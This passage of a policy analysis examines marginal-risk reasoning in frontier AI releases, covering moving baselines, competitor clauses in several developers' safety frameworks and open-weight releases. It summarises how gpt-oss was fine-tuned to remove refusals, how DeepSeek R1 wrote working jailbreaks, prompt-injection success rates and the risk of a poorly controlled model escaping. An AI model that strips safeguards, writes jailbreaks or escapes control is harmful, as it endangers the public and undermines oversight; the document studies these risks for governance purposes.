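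*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers shift towards moving, post-AI baselines, which include the risk from existing models, each new model may look only slightly riskier than the last while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper also reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. An outsider who learns that a release adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, but doesn't know the baseline, cannot tell whether the total is now 1.5% or 11%. The paper recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high.

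The warning also appears in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. It compares the problem to a "boiling frog", after the story of a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating up. Minor increases in risk that continue indefinitely could "inadvertently lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology". The report therefore calls for companies or regulators to settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before analysing marginal risk.

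A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeated the warning that small increases can add up to a large total, but it presented marginal risk more cautiously. The 2025 edition had reported a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging open models by their marginal risk, whereas the 2026 edition calls this "one approach" and says that it is complex in practice. The 2025 definition gave non-AI technology as its example of a baseline, although the text also mentioned closed models. The 2026 definition measures the increase beyond the risk from "existing models or other technologies", so its baseline explicitly includes earlier AI releases.

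These are warnings about what a moving baseline permits. They do not measure how much risk has accumulated.

A rising total isn't necessarily a mistake. If each release's benefits outweigh the risk it adds, and the benefits add up as the risks do, the whole series is worth having. But a fixed tolerance for added risk ignores benefits. Developers may also round each small increase down to zero, which leaves 20 real increases out of the total. And if there is a level of risk that no benefit would justify, comparing each release with the one before cannot show when the series has passed it.

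### When nothing accumulates

The risk of misuse by well-informed attackers stays level if new releases only match the most dangerous model already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats the added risk as minimal when an open model merely repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. In the example, 20 releases of this kind would leave the risk at 1%. If five of the 20 were more dangerous than anything before them and added 0.5 points each, the risk would end at 3.5%. (The exceptions for accidents and loss of control still apply.)

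This condition can hold for most releases and still fail for the series as a whole. If closed models keep improving and the gap between closed and open models stays the same, open models must be improving too. So from time to time, someone publishes a model more capable than any that people could download before. Those releases raise the total, even if many near-duplicates appear in between.

Nothing accumulates, either, if defences improve as fast as the increases arrive. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. The result depends on how much risk the defences remove between one release and the next:

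- If they remove 0.5 points each time, the year ends at 1%, where it began.
- If they remove 0.3 points each time, the risk still grows by 0.2 points per release and ends at 5%.
- If they remove a tenth of whatever risk exists at the time, the year ends at about 4.1%, and the risk eventually levels off at 4.5%.

In the last case the risk stops growing, but only after reaching more than four times its original level. A developer that relies on better defences therefore has to show how fast they are improving, because some improvement can be found in almost any field.

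The evidence on safeguards is mixed. The 2026 edition gives developers' own figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. Across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, these figures show attacks succeeding less often over time, but the success rate remained fairly high when attackers had ten attempts. The figures cover one type of attack on the models themselves and do not show whether hospitals, banks or power companies are improving their defences at the same rate.

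Total risk could also fall if dangerous models went out of use, but nobody can recall an open one. The 2025 edition notes that the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open models of its time, fit on a USB stick. Hosting platforms can delete a model, which according to the 2026 edition is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. An open release can therefore raise the baseline in a day, while lowering it again requires better defences, which may take years.

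### Errors that hide or enlarge the increases

The example so far assumes that developers measure risk perfectly, but a real test may miss a small increase. The 2025 edition describes early studies in which people with internet access alone found information relevant to biological weapons about as often as people who also had an AI model. It concludes that the chatbots of 2023 did not significantly increase the risk. Such a finding is stronger evidence against a large increase than against a small one.

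Suppose evaluators give a difficult laboratory task to two groups of 100 people, one using the previous model and the other using the new one. In this invented example, the true success rate is 10% with the previous model and 15% with the new one. By the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial of this size would detect the difference less than one time in five. If four successive models each raise the rate by five points, it reaches 30%, but each trial comparing a model with its predecessor will probably miss the increase. A single trial comparing the fourth model with the original would detect the total increase about 95% of the time. Evaluators who compare each model only with the last one therefore accept any increase too small for their test to detect, even if they never chose to set a tolerance.

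Estimation errors can also inflate the baseline. Suppose a developer estimates the capability of five competing models that are in fact equally good, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The average of the estimates will be about right, but the developer wants the most capable model as its baseline, so it picks the highest estimate, which is probably too high. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of the five overstates the true capability by about 1.16 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures the typical size of an error).

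On a test where all five models have a true score of 50 and the standard deviation is 5, the measured baseline is about 56. A new model with a true score of 55 then seems to add nothing, although it is five points above any available model. After its release, the true baseline is 55, and the next developer can make the same mistake from a higher starting point.

The overstatement grows with the number of models, from about 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.54 for ten. It is smaller if one model is clearly ahead, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to the right model. It is also smaller if a faulty test skews every model's score in the same direction, though that creates a different error. The developer can largely avoid the problem by retesting the apparent leader and using only the second result, which is easier with an open model than a closed one.

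A developer looking for the competitor with the weakest safeguards faces the same difficulty, since it will tend to pick one whose safeguards it has underestimated. Williams and colleagues explain why such underestimates are likely. Companies may keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders cannot identify all of them by watching how a model behaves. Companies may also overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', especially when competition gives them a reason to.

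Finally, the risk from a model can grow after its developer has assessed it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives DeepSeek's R1 as an example. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around a model's refusals, and further training by others can weaken its protections. If each of the 20 releases in the worked example added another 0.3 percentage points after its assessment, the risk would reach 17% by the end of the year instead of 11%. Later developers would include the extra risk in their baseline, even though no developer had approved it in an assessment.

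### Counting releases that have not happened yet

A developer can raise its baseline further by including models it expects competitors to release. This could produce the mutual recklessness that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns about.

Suppose the yearly risk is 1%, and developers A and B each have an unreleased model that would raise it to 3%. The models are equivalent, so releasing both would also raise the risk to 3%. Each developer allows its release to add at most 0.5 percentage points. Measured against the current 1%, either model would add two points and exceed the limit. But if A assumes that B will release, A's baseline is already 3%, so its own model adds nothing and can be released. B can reason the same way about A. Both then release their models, the risk triples, and both predictions turn out to be correct. If each had expected the other to hold back, both models would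 have exceeded the limit and stayed unreleased, so those predictions would also have been correct.

The developers don't even need to be certain. If A thinks that B will release with probability *q*, the increase that A expects to cause is

(1 − *q*) × 2 percentage points

This falls within the tolerance once *q* reaches 75%. If two developers each think there is a 75% chance that the other will release, both will release, so the release each thought likely is certain to happen.

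Gradual accumulation needs many small steps, but this argument allows an increase of four times the tolerance in a single round. The argument can fail if A releases earlier than B would have. If B would have waited six months, A's early release exposes the world to the higher risk for an extra half year. At two extra points a year, that adds one point, which exceeds the tolerance. If B would have waited three months, the extra exposure is 0.5 points and A just passes. A developer that relies on a competitor's plans therefore needs to know both whether and when the competitor will act, and companies seldom tell competitors either.

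### Slow accumulation and sudden collapse

Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways that comparisons with competitors could erode safety standards. In the boiling-frog process, many small decisions add up unnoticed. In a race to the bottom, one company abandons its safeguards and the rest quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

Suppose five developers have models capable of serious harm, but their safeguards keep the yearly risk at 1%. One of them drops its safeguards, and the risk jumps to 6%. That five-point increase exceeds every tolerance used so far, but a company that has never adopted a tolerance, or decides to ignore its own, can still go ahead. The other four now use 6% as their baseline. Each finds that dropping its own safeguards would add only 0.5 points, and within a few weeks all four have dropped them, bringing the risk to 8%.

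Most of this increase comes from the company that disregarded the test. The other four applied it correctly, but the least careful company in effect sets the standard for the whole industry. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same concern, noting that irresponsible developers can shift the baseline for everyone.

A sudden collapse is easy to see, and Williams and colleagues suggest that a government or regulator might be able to interrupt it. Public anger might also restrain the companies, since people would notice several of them dropping their protections at once. With slow accumulation, no single event stands out, so someone has to monitor the total. Williams and colleagues expect the public to react less immediately to a gradual increase, though researchers, campaigners or journalists could still notice the trend, particularly after a visible incident.

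After a sudden jump to 8%, developers may also go back to releasing models that each add 0.5 points. They would be starting from 8%, and would not need to mention in any later assessment that the figure had once been 1%.

### Does most of the risk come from the first developer?

Krueger argues that marginal risk can't be very small when there are only three to ten leading developers. On a simple calculation, one developer's share would be between a tenth and a third of the total risk. He reasons that if the total is unacceptable, a share that large probably is too.

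One reader replied that most of the risk may come with the first developer, leaving little for the others to add. The reader imagined several developers trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding. Whoever gets there first decides the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that the system is safe enough to protect the world from later, dangerous ones. The chance of catastrophe is then

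0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

where *n* is the number of developers.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The arithmetic is correct, and Krueger accepted that his simple calculation overestimates marginal risk when one developer is enough to cause the disaster. His calculation is more accurate when the risks are small, as in the earlier example of twenty models that each had a 1% chance of failing.

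The table also shows why marginal figures are a poor way to assign responsibility. The three developers are identical, so any of them can call itself the third and truthfully say that the world would be only 2.88 points safer without it. Together, the three claims cover 8.64 of the 89.28 total points. The other 80.64 points appear in nobody's assessment, although the three developers cause all of them.

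The reader acknowledged that the calculation leaves out coordination. If one developer stops alone, the total falls by 2.88 percentage points, but if all three agree to stop, it falls by the full 89.28. The calculation also leaves out how a new competitor affects the developers already in the race. If a third developer made all of them hurry, and the chance of a safe system fell from 10% to 8%, the total would be about 91.3%. The third developer would have added about 4.9 points instead of 2.9.

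Another assumption is that the developers succeed or fail independently. This favours Krueger's side, because shared technology would make the third developer's contribution even smaller, as shared flaws did in the earlier example.

The calculation also treats each developer as going from harmless to catastrophic in a single step. Real developers build a series of models and can compare each one with the last. Even the first developer's 72 points would pass the test if they were spread over 144 releases, each adding 0.5 points.

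## What do AI developers' policies say about a competitor's release?

Several companies have already written comparisons with competitors into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. Thirteen organisations had published such a framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counted at least six that refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

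Frameworks usually work in two stages. The developer tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold and, if it has, must put particular safeguards in place. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a new model with what already exists when they decide whether it has reached the threshold, so another developer's model can keep the new one from counting as dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted competitor clauses, which let a company weaken the safeguards on a model that has crossed the threshold.

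Outsiders are more likely to notice when a company uses a competitor clause than when it uses a marginal-risk comparison to keep its model below the threshold. A company that uses the clause has already declared its model dangerous and may have promised to announce any change, while a company whose model stays below the threshold may have nothing to announce.

### Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an "imminent global catastrophe" that AI could help to stop. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

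Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, contained a much broader clause. It covered the possibility that another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because the increase in risk attributable to it "would be small". It would then also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

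The justification had changed along with the trigger. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to defend the world against a reckless developer. In 2024, it might loosen them because keeping them would achieve little, which is the marginal-risk argument. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards could now be enough to trigger this, and Anthropic no longer had to consult the authorities before acting. But the duty to acknowledge the overall risk is unusual. It is also valuable, because a company that kept this promise would have to discuss the total risk, which a comparison with a competitor otherwise leaves out.

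The clause remained in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. In that version, Anthropic relaxed one of its security standards without using the competitor clause. According to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

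In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that introduced regular reports on the risk from all its deployed models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

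Under the 2024 clause, a competitor mattered only if its safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's, but under the rule that Semafor described, even a careful competitor could free Anthropic from the duty to pause by being close behind. If none of the leading developers has a significant lead, a pledge in this form would not oblige any of them to pause.

In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. This lets the company act cautiously, but outsiders would have known in advance when to expect a pause if the policy had required one. Anthropic's summaries of the next two revisions, the later of which took effect on 26 May, do not mention competitors.

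### OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025 as section 4.3 of the second version, under the heading "Marginal risk".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical capability if it could open a new route. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Normally, OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

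Section 4.3 provides an exception for cases where another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has occurred.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
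- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes the trigger as a competitor releasing a high-risk system. The framework itself is broader and also covers a system that a competitor has developed but not released. Outsiders usually cannot test an unreleased system, and the public cannot yet misuse it.

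OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and no outside body has to agree. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Competitors can also influence an ordinary release decision. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how other developers protect models that have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI does not say whether a high baseline should make the group more cautious or more willing to accept weaker safeguards.

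In the second case, competitors would have lowered OpenAI's standard without a formal adjustment under section 4.3, and it is unclear whether the conditions in that section would apply. Public evidence is also easier to obtain than rigorous confirmation. Outsiders might still learn that a competitor's model had influenced the decision, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may summarise or redact it.

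Other parts of the framework use fixed baselines. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release can therefore change the safeguards the model needs, but not its rating.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, it classified its new model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement. News coverage up to 1 December does not mention a finished rewrite, so section 4.3 appears to still apply unchanged.

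OpenAI's practice became stricter in the meantime, even though its policy has a clause that permits weaker safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes how OpenAI paused training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

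### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not refer to marginal risk relative to competitors. The February 2025 version added such a reference, stating that the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind removed this line in September 2025.

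The idea remained in other parts of the September version. Google DeepMind explained that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. It also reserved the right to adjust its recommended security levels, for example if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This new provision concerns security (protecting the weights from theft), while the old line had made the company's adoption of its protocols uncertain in general.

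The marginal-risk argument for relaxing security is strong if an equivalent model is open-weight, because a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. But a "publicly available" model could also be a closed one that people use through a website, and its weights might be poorly protected but not yet stolen. If Google DeepMind relaxed its own security in response, thieves would have two easy targets instead of one.

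Meta's February 2025 framework included the comparison in its risk thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified. A model was critical only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

Taken literally, this test could miss very dangerous models. Suppose Meta and another company each have a model that would let a small group carry out the same attack. Because the group could use either model, neither uniquely enables the attack, although the attack would be impossible if neither existed. It is also unclear whether a model would count if it raised the chance of an attack from 10% to 50%, since the attack might have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

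They also describe how Meta's policy could affect other companies. Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release a model below its critical threshold, so it may accept weaker safeguards. Developers that use Meta's models as a baseline could then weaken their own safeguards.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, considers how much capability a model adds to currently available tools and information, explicitly including open-weight models. The baseline therefore shifts as new tools and models become available. But this comparison is one part of a wider assessment that also covers safeguards and conditions in society.

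Amazon's framework of the same month is the least clear about competitors. Under it, Amazon assesses whether a model gives material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Existing tools might include other companies' models, but the only example is internet search. If Amazon compares its models only with search engines, its baseline changes little when a competitor releases a dangerous model.

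The table compares these provisions as they stood in October 2025, with Anthropic's original exception for contrast.

| Company and version | Baseline | When it applies | Evidence required | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless developer's activity | An "extreme emergency" | Likely global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult government authorities |
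| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 versions | A competitor with weaker safeguards | The competitor passes, or will soon pass, a threshold | No standard in the clause | Acknowledge the overall risk and argue for US regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor with weaker safeguards | The competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, and stronger safeguards than the competitor's | Announce the change and share supporting information |
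| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | Its own model's capabilities are not meaningfully different | No standard in the provision | None in the provision |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | Whenever Meta applies its critical threshold | For a critical rating, a finding that the scenario would not occur without the model | None in the provision |
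| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Whenever Microsoft assesses a tracked capability | Capability tests and a wider assessment of risk | None in the provision |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Whenever Amazon applies its biological or cyber thresholds, among others | Evidence of material uplift | None in the provision |

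OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of those that let a company weaken its safeguards, and the only one that limits how far they can fall relative to a competitor's.

### How far could safeguards fall?

OpenAI wrote that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom". This condition sets no minimum of its own, because the permitted level depends entirely on other companies. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 (none) to 100 (the strongest available), and OpenAI's safeguards on a dangerous model score 80. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 40, the condition would allow OpenAI to go down to 41. If another competitor later releases a model at 30, OpenAI could go down to 31. Its safeguards would then have fallen by 49 points without breaking the condition.

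Still, the condition lets OpenAI follow a competitor down but not go lower, so its clause never creates a new lowest level for the industry. If every developer followed the same rule, the lowest level could fall only if one of them broke or rewrote its policy, or if a company without such a policy released a dangerous model. Anthropic's 2024 clause, by contrast, did not stop the company from going below a competitor at 40, though its justification depended on the extra risk being small.

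OpenAI could lower its safeguards as long as they stayed more protective than the competitor's. This condition is weakest when the competitor's model is open-weight, because publishing the weights disables several kinds of safeguard. Almost any closed model has stronger safeguards than an open one, so the condition would rule out very little.

A single scale also makes the comparison look easier than it is. One company's model might refuse dangerous requests more often than a competitor's, while its weights are easier to steal. Which company is more protective overall then depends on whether theft or misuse by ordinary users is the greater danger. OpenAI has not published a way to combine the two kinds of protection.

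Even if the comparison with a competitor allows a reduction from 80 to 41, OpenAI could make it only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. For misuse, that depends on whether attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from combining it with OpenAI's. For loss of control, the condition would be very hard to meet, since a second poorly controlled model could nearly double the chance of a disaster. If OpenAI assessed this risk honestly, it would probably keep its safeguards against an escaping model unchanged.

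The objection that accidents increase with the number of users is weaker here, because section 4.3 concerns safeguards against very large-scale harm. Lowering protections against biological weapons, for example, would not directly make a chatbot's medical advice worse.

But OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase, and it tests each adjustment separately. Suppose the yearly risk of severe harm is 1%. A competitor's release raises it to 3%, and OpenAI then lowers its safeguards from 80 to 41, which adds 0.1 percentage points. A second competitor adds two points, and OpenAI lowers its safeguards to 31, which adds another 0.1. OpenAI could reasonably call each of its increases too small to matter, but the risk is now 5.2%. Competitors caused nearly all of the rise, and OpenAI could not have prevented their share by keeping its safeguards at 80. The condition limits how much risk OpenAI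 adds, but it does not help anyone decide whether 5.2% is too much.

Another OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, might supply the missing limit. Published in May 2026, it explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has no competitor clause. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce the risk enough. This limit applies to the risk from OpenAI's model, even if a competitor's model is riskier. The policy also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

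OpenAI would apparently have to respect this limit even if it lowered its safeguards under section 4.3. But the policy gives no numerical probability for an acceptable risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether a model is within the limit. The new policy also does not replace the older Preparedness Framework. When it published the new policy, OpenAI (2026) described that framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

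### What would a developer need to know?

To use a competitor clause properly, a developer has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker than the developer's, and that lowering the developer's safeguards would add little risk. If each judgement has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. Williams and colleagues found that companies' frameworks do not explain how they would make these judgements or deal with the difficulties involved.

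Capability is probably the easiest to check, at least after release. Companies can test each other's models, and some have collaborated on evaluations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But the clauses can apply before release. Anthropic's covered a competitor "on track" to pass a threshold, and OpenAI's covers a system that a competitor has developed but not released. A company may then have to rely on leaks, announcements or guesses about a model it cannot use.

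Developers are far from having a common measure of capability, as OpenAI's later proposals show. In late 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared safety standards that would limit how far AI systems could exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The scores also don't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders could not verify them because the company had calculated them with internal code.

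Safeguards are harder to assess because many can't be seen from outside the company. A competitor can send a model dangerous requests and count the refusals, but it can't easily see how quickly staff investigate suspicious accounts or who inside the company has access to the weights. The ways OpenAI lists to test its own safeguards include reviewing the past performance of its monitoring teams and counting how many successful attempts to get around refusals it has detected. To apply those two measures to another company's model, OpenAI would need that company's records.

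Different methods can also give similar protection. One developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, while another trains the model to refuse. A company that looks only for its own method could wrongly conclude that a competitor has no comparable protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies do not seem to have rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to be able to compare them reliably with a competitor's.

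A developer can download and test a competitor's open-weight model, which removes much of this uncertainty. Verification is therefore easiest when the competitor's model is open, which is also when OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective rules out the least.

Even if a developer knew everything about the competitor's release, it would still have to predict how its own change would affect risk. Anthropic's clause referred to a "small" increase in risk and OpenAI's to one that is not "meaningful". A company needs a number, or at least a rule, to apply either word consistently. It also has to decide which safeguards to relax and by how much, since a competitor's weak refusals do not by themselves justify weaker protection against theft.

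OpenAI has described facing the same lack of information when it took precautions itself. After pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, it cited the pause as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom. A developer in that position does not know enough to conclude that its competitors are careless. If it honestly applied OpenAI's standard of rigorous confirmation, it could seldom use the clause against a closed model.

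### Why do companies want such clauses?

The companies' stated reason is that safeguards achieve less if other developers do not adopt them. Anthropic wrote that it would add little risk. OpenAI wrote that another developer could limit how much OpenAI's safeguards reduce risk, and Google DeepMind wrote that some measures work only if the whole field adopts them. Safeguards also take money and staff time that a company might put to better use, for example on defences against the competitor's model.

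Competition is the other likely reason. Williams and colleagues point out that none of the frameworks mentions it, but strict safeguards can delay a product or make it less useful. The Frontier Model Forum explicitly warned that fixed baselines could handicap careful developers. When OpenAI paused training, it also acknowledged a competitive disadvantage and argued that common standards would spare careful companies from it.

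Strong safeguards can also benefit a company commercially. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and employees, prepare a company for future regulation and limit reputational damage after an accident. A company that considers only the disadvantages of exceeding its competitors' standards will therefore match those standards too readily.

A written clause has an advantage over an unconditional promise that a company would abandon under pressure, because outsiders can read the conditions in advance and complain if the company ignores them. It might also discourage competitors from cutting safeguards to gain customers, since the company could cut its own and reduce their advantage. Shops use price-matching guarantees in a similar way, but their customers benefit from the lower price, whereas matching weak safeguards exposes the public to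 more risk. The deterrent fails if the competitor gives its model away or does not care about losing the advantage.

The conditions could also discourage honest use of a clause. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may face a particularly strong legal claim if it recognises a risk, introduces safeguards and then weakens them because of a competitor. The company could hardly argue later that nobody had foreseen the harm, and a public announcement under section 4.3 would give a claimant useful evidence. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore keep its safeguards, which would be a good result. It might instead weaken them without invoking the clause, either by judging that weaker safeguards are sufficient or by amending its policy.

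## Have open-weight releases lowered the standard for the next release?

Open-weight releases have raised the baseline for later ones, because each new leading model gives people more capability than they could download before. It is harder to show that developers have responded by asking for less evidence or accepting weaker safeguards. In the best-documented case, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models but also required it to stay below a fixed capability threshold. In 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI released highly capable open models whose safeguards did little to stop misuse. That same year, Anthropic, OpenAI and, once, Z.ai held models back.

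### From internet searches to other models

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, before the marginal-risk test entered the debate. In *Llama 2* (2023), the company gave reasons for the release that did not depend on what other models could do: outsiders could help improve the models and make them safer, and small businesses could build on them without paying to train their own. Meta also supplied a guide and sample code for developers who wanted to add safety measures.

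For biological weapons, researchers soon settled on internet search as the comparison. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which about ten undergraduates used chatbots. The researchers saw potential for uplift but did not check what the students could have found online. Later studies randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. By December 2024, none of these studies had found a statistically significant increase in risk. The largest was probably OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises its result as mild uplift at most, which was not significant after a correction for testing many outcomes.

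Meta used the same design for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, which served as the baseline for marginal risk. The others also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers. Meta found no significant uplift from the models. After experts checked the results, it concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would increase "ecosystem risk" from such weapons.

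Meta tested the model with tools that a motivated attacker might add to an ordinary chatbot, and used a preliminary study to check that the main study had enough participants. But writing a plan is only one part of an attack, and a result that is not statistically significant cannot rule out a small increase.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and added a safety statement when it revised its paper for a journal. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model's safeguards with those of other leading models, but not how much help each model could give an attacker. DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It rated R1 higher when combined with DeepSeek's risk control system.

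This comparison is of limited use for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads R1 can run it without the risk control system and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, train away its refusals. Two models that refuse equally often can therefore pose very different risks if only one can be downloaded.

Independent tests were also less favourable. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe requests and seemed considerably less safe than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. R1 could also write jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta. R1 therefore made models that were already public easier to misuse, and a comparison of R1 with one other model would miss this effect.

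### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), they argued that developers of open models had been examining the wrong version. Those developers reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can change the model after downloading it. The paper cited Llama 3 as an example, although Meta had also run its uplift study.

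They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from nothing. The test then had four parts:

1. *Removing refusals.* They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Its general abilities did not suffer.
2. *Biology.* They trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
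3. *Hacking.* They trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. *Comparison.* They tested the result against three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and against o3, a closed OpenAI model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used the results to judge whether an attacker could modify gpt-oss to reach OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology or hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model fell short. The company also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not.

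The biology results were mixed. The table combines the two documents, which tested slightly different versions of the model.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss and the other open models | gpt-oss and human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the expert at the 80th percentile (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
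| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Long questions about creating biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Above the estimated expert score (20%) |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | Significantly better than the other open models | Below the expert at the 80th percentile (36.4%) |

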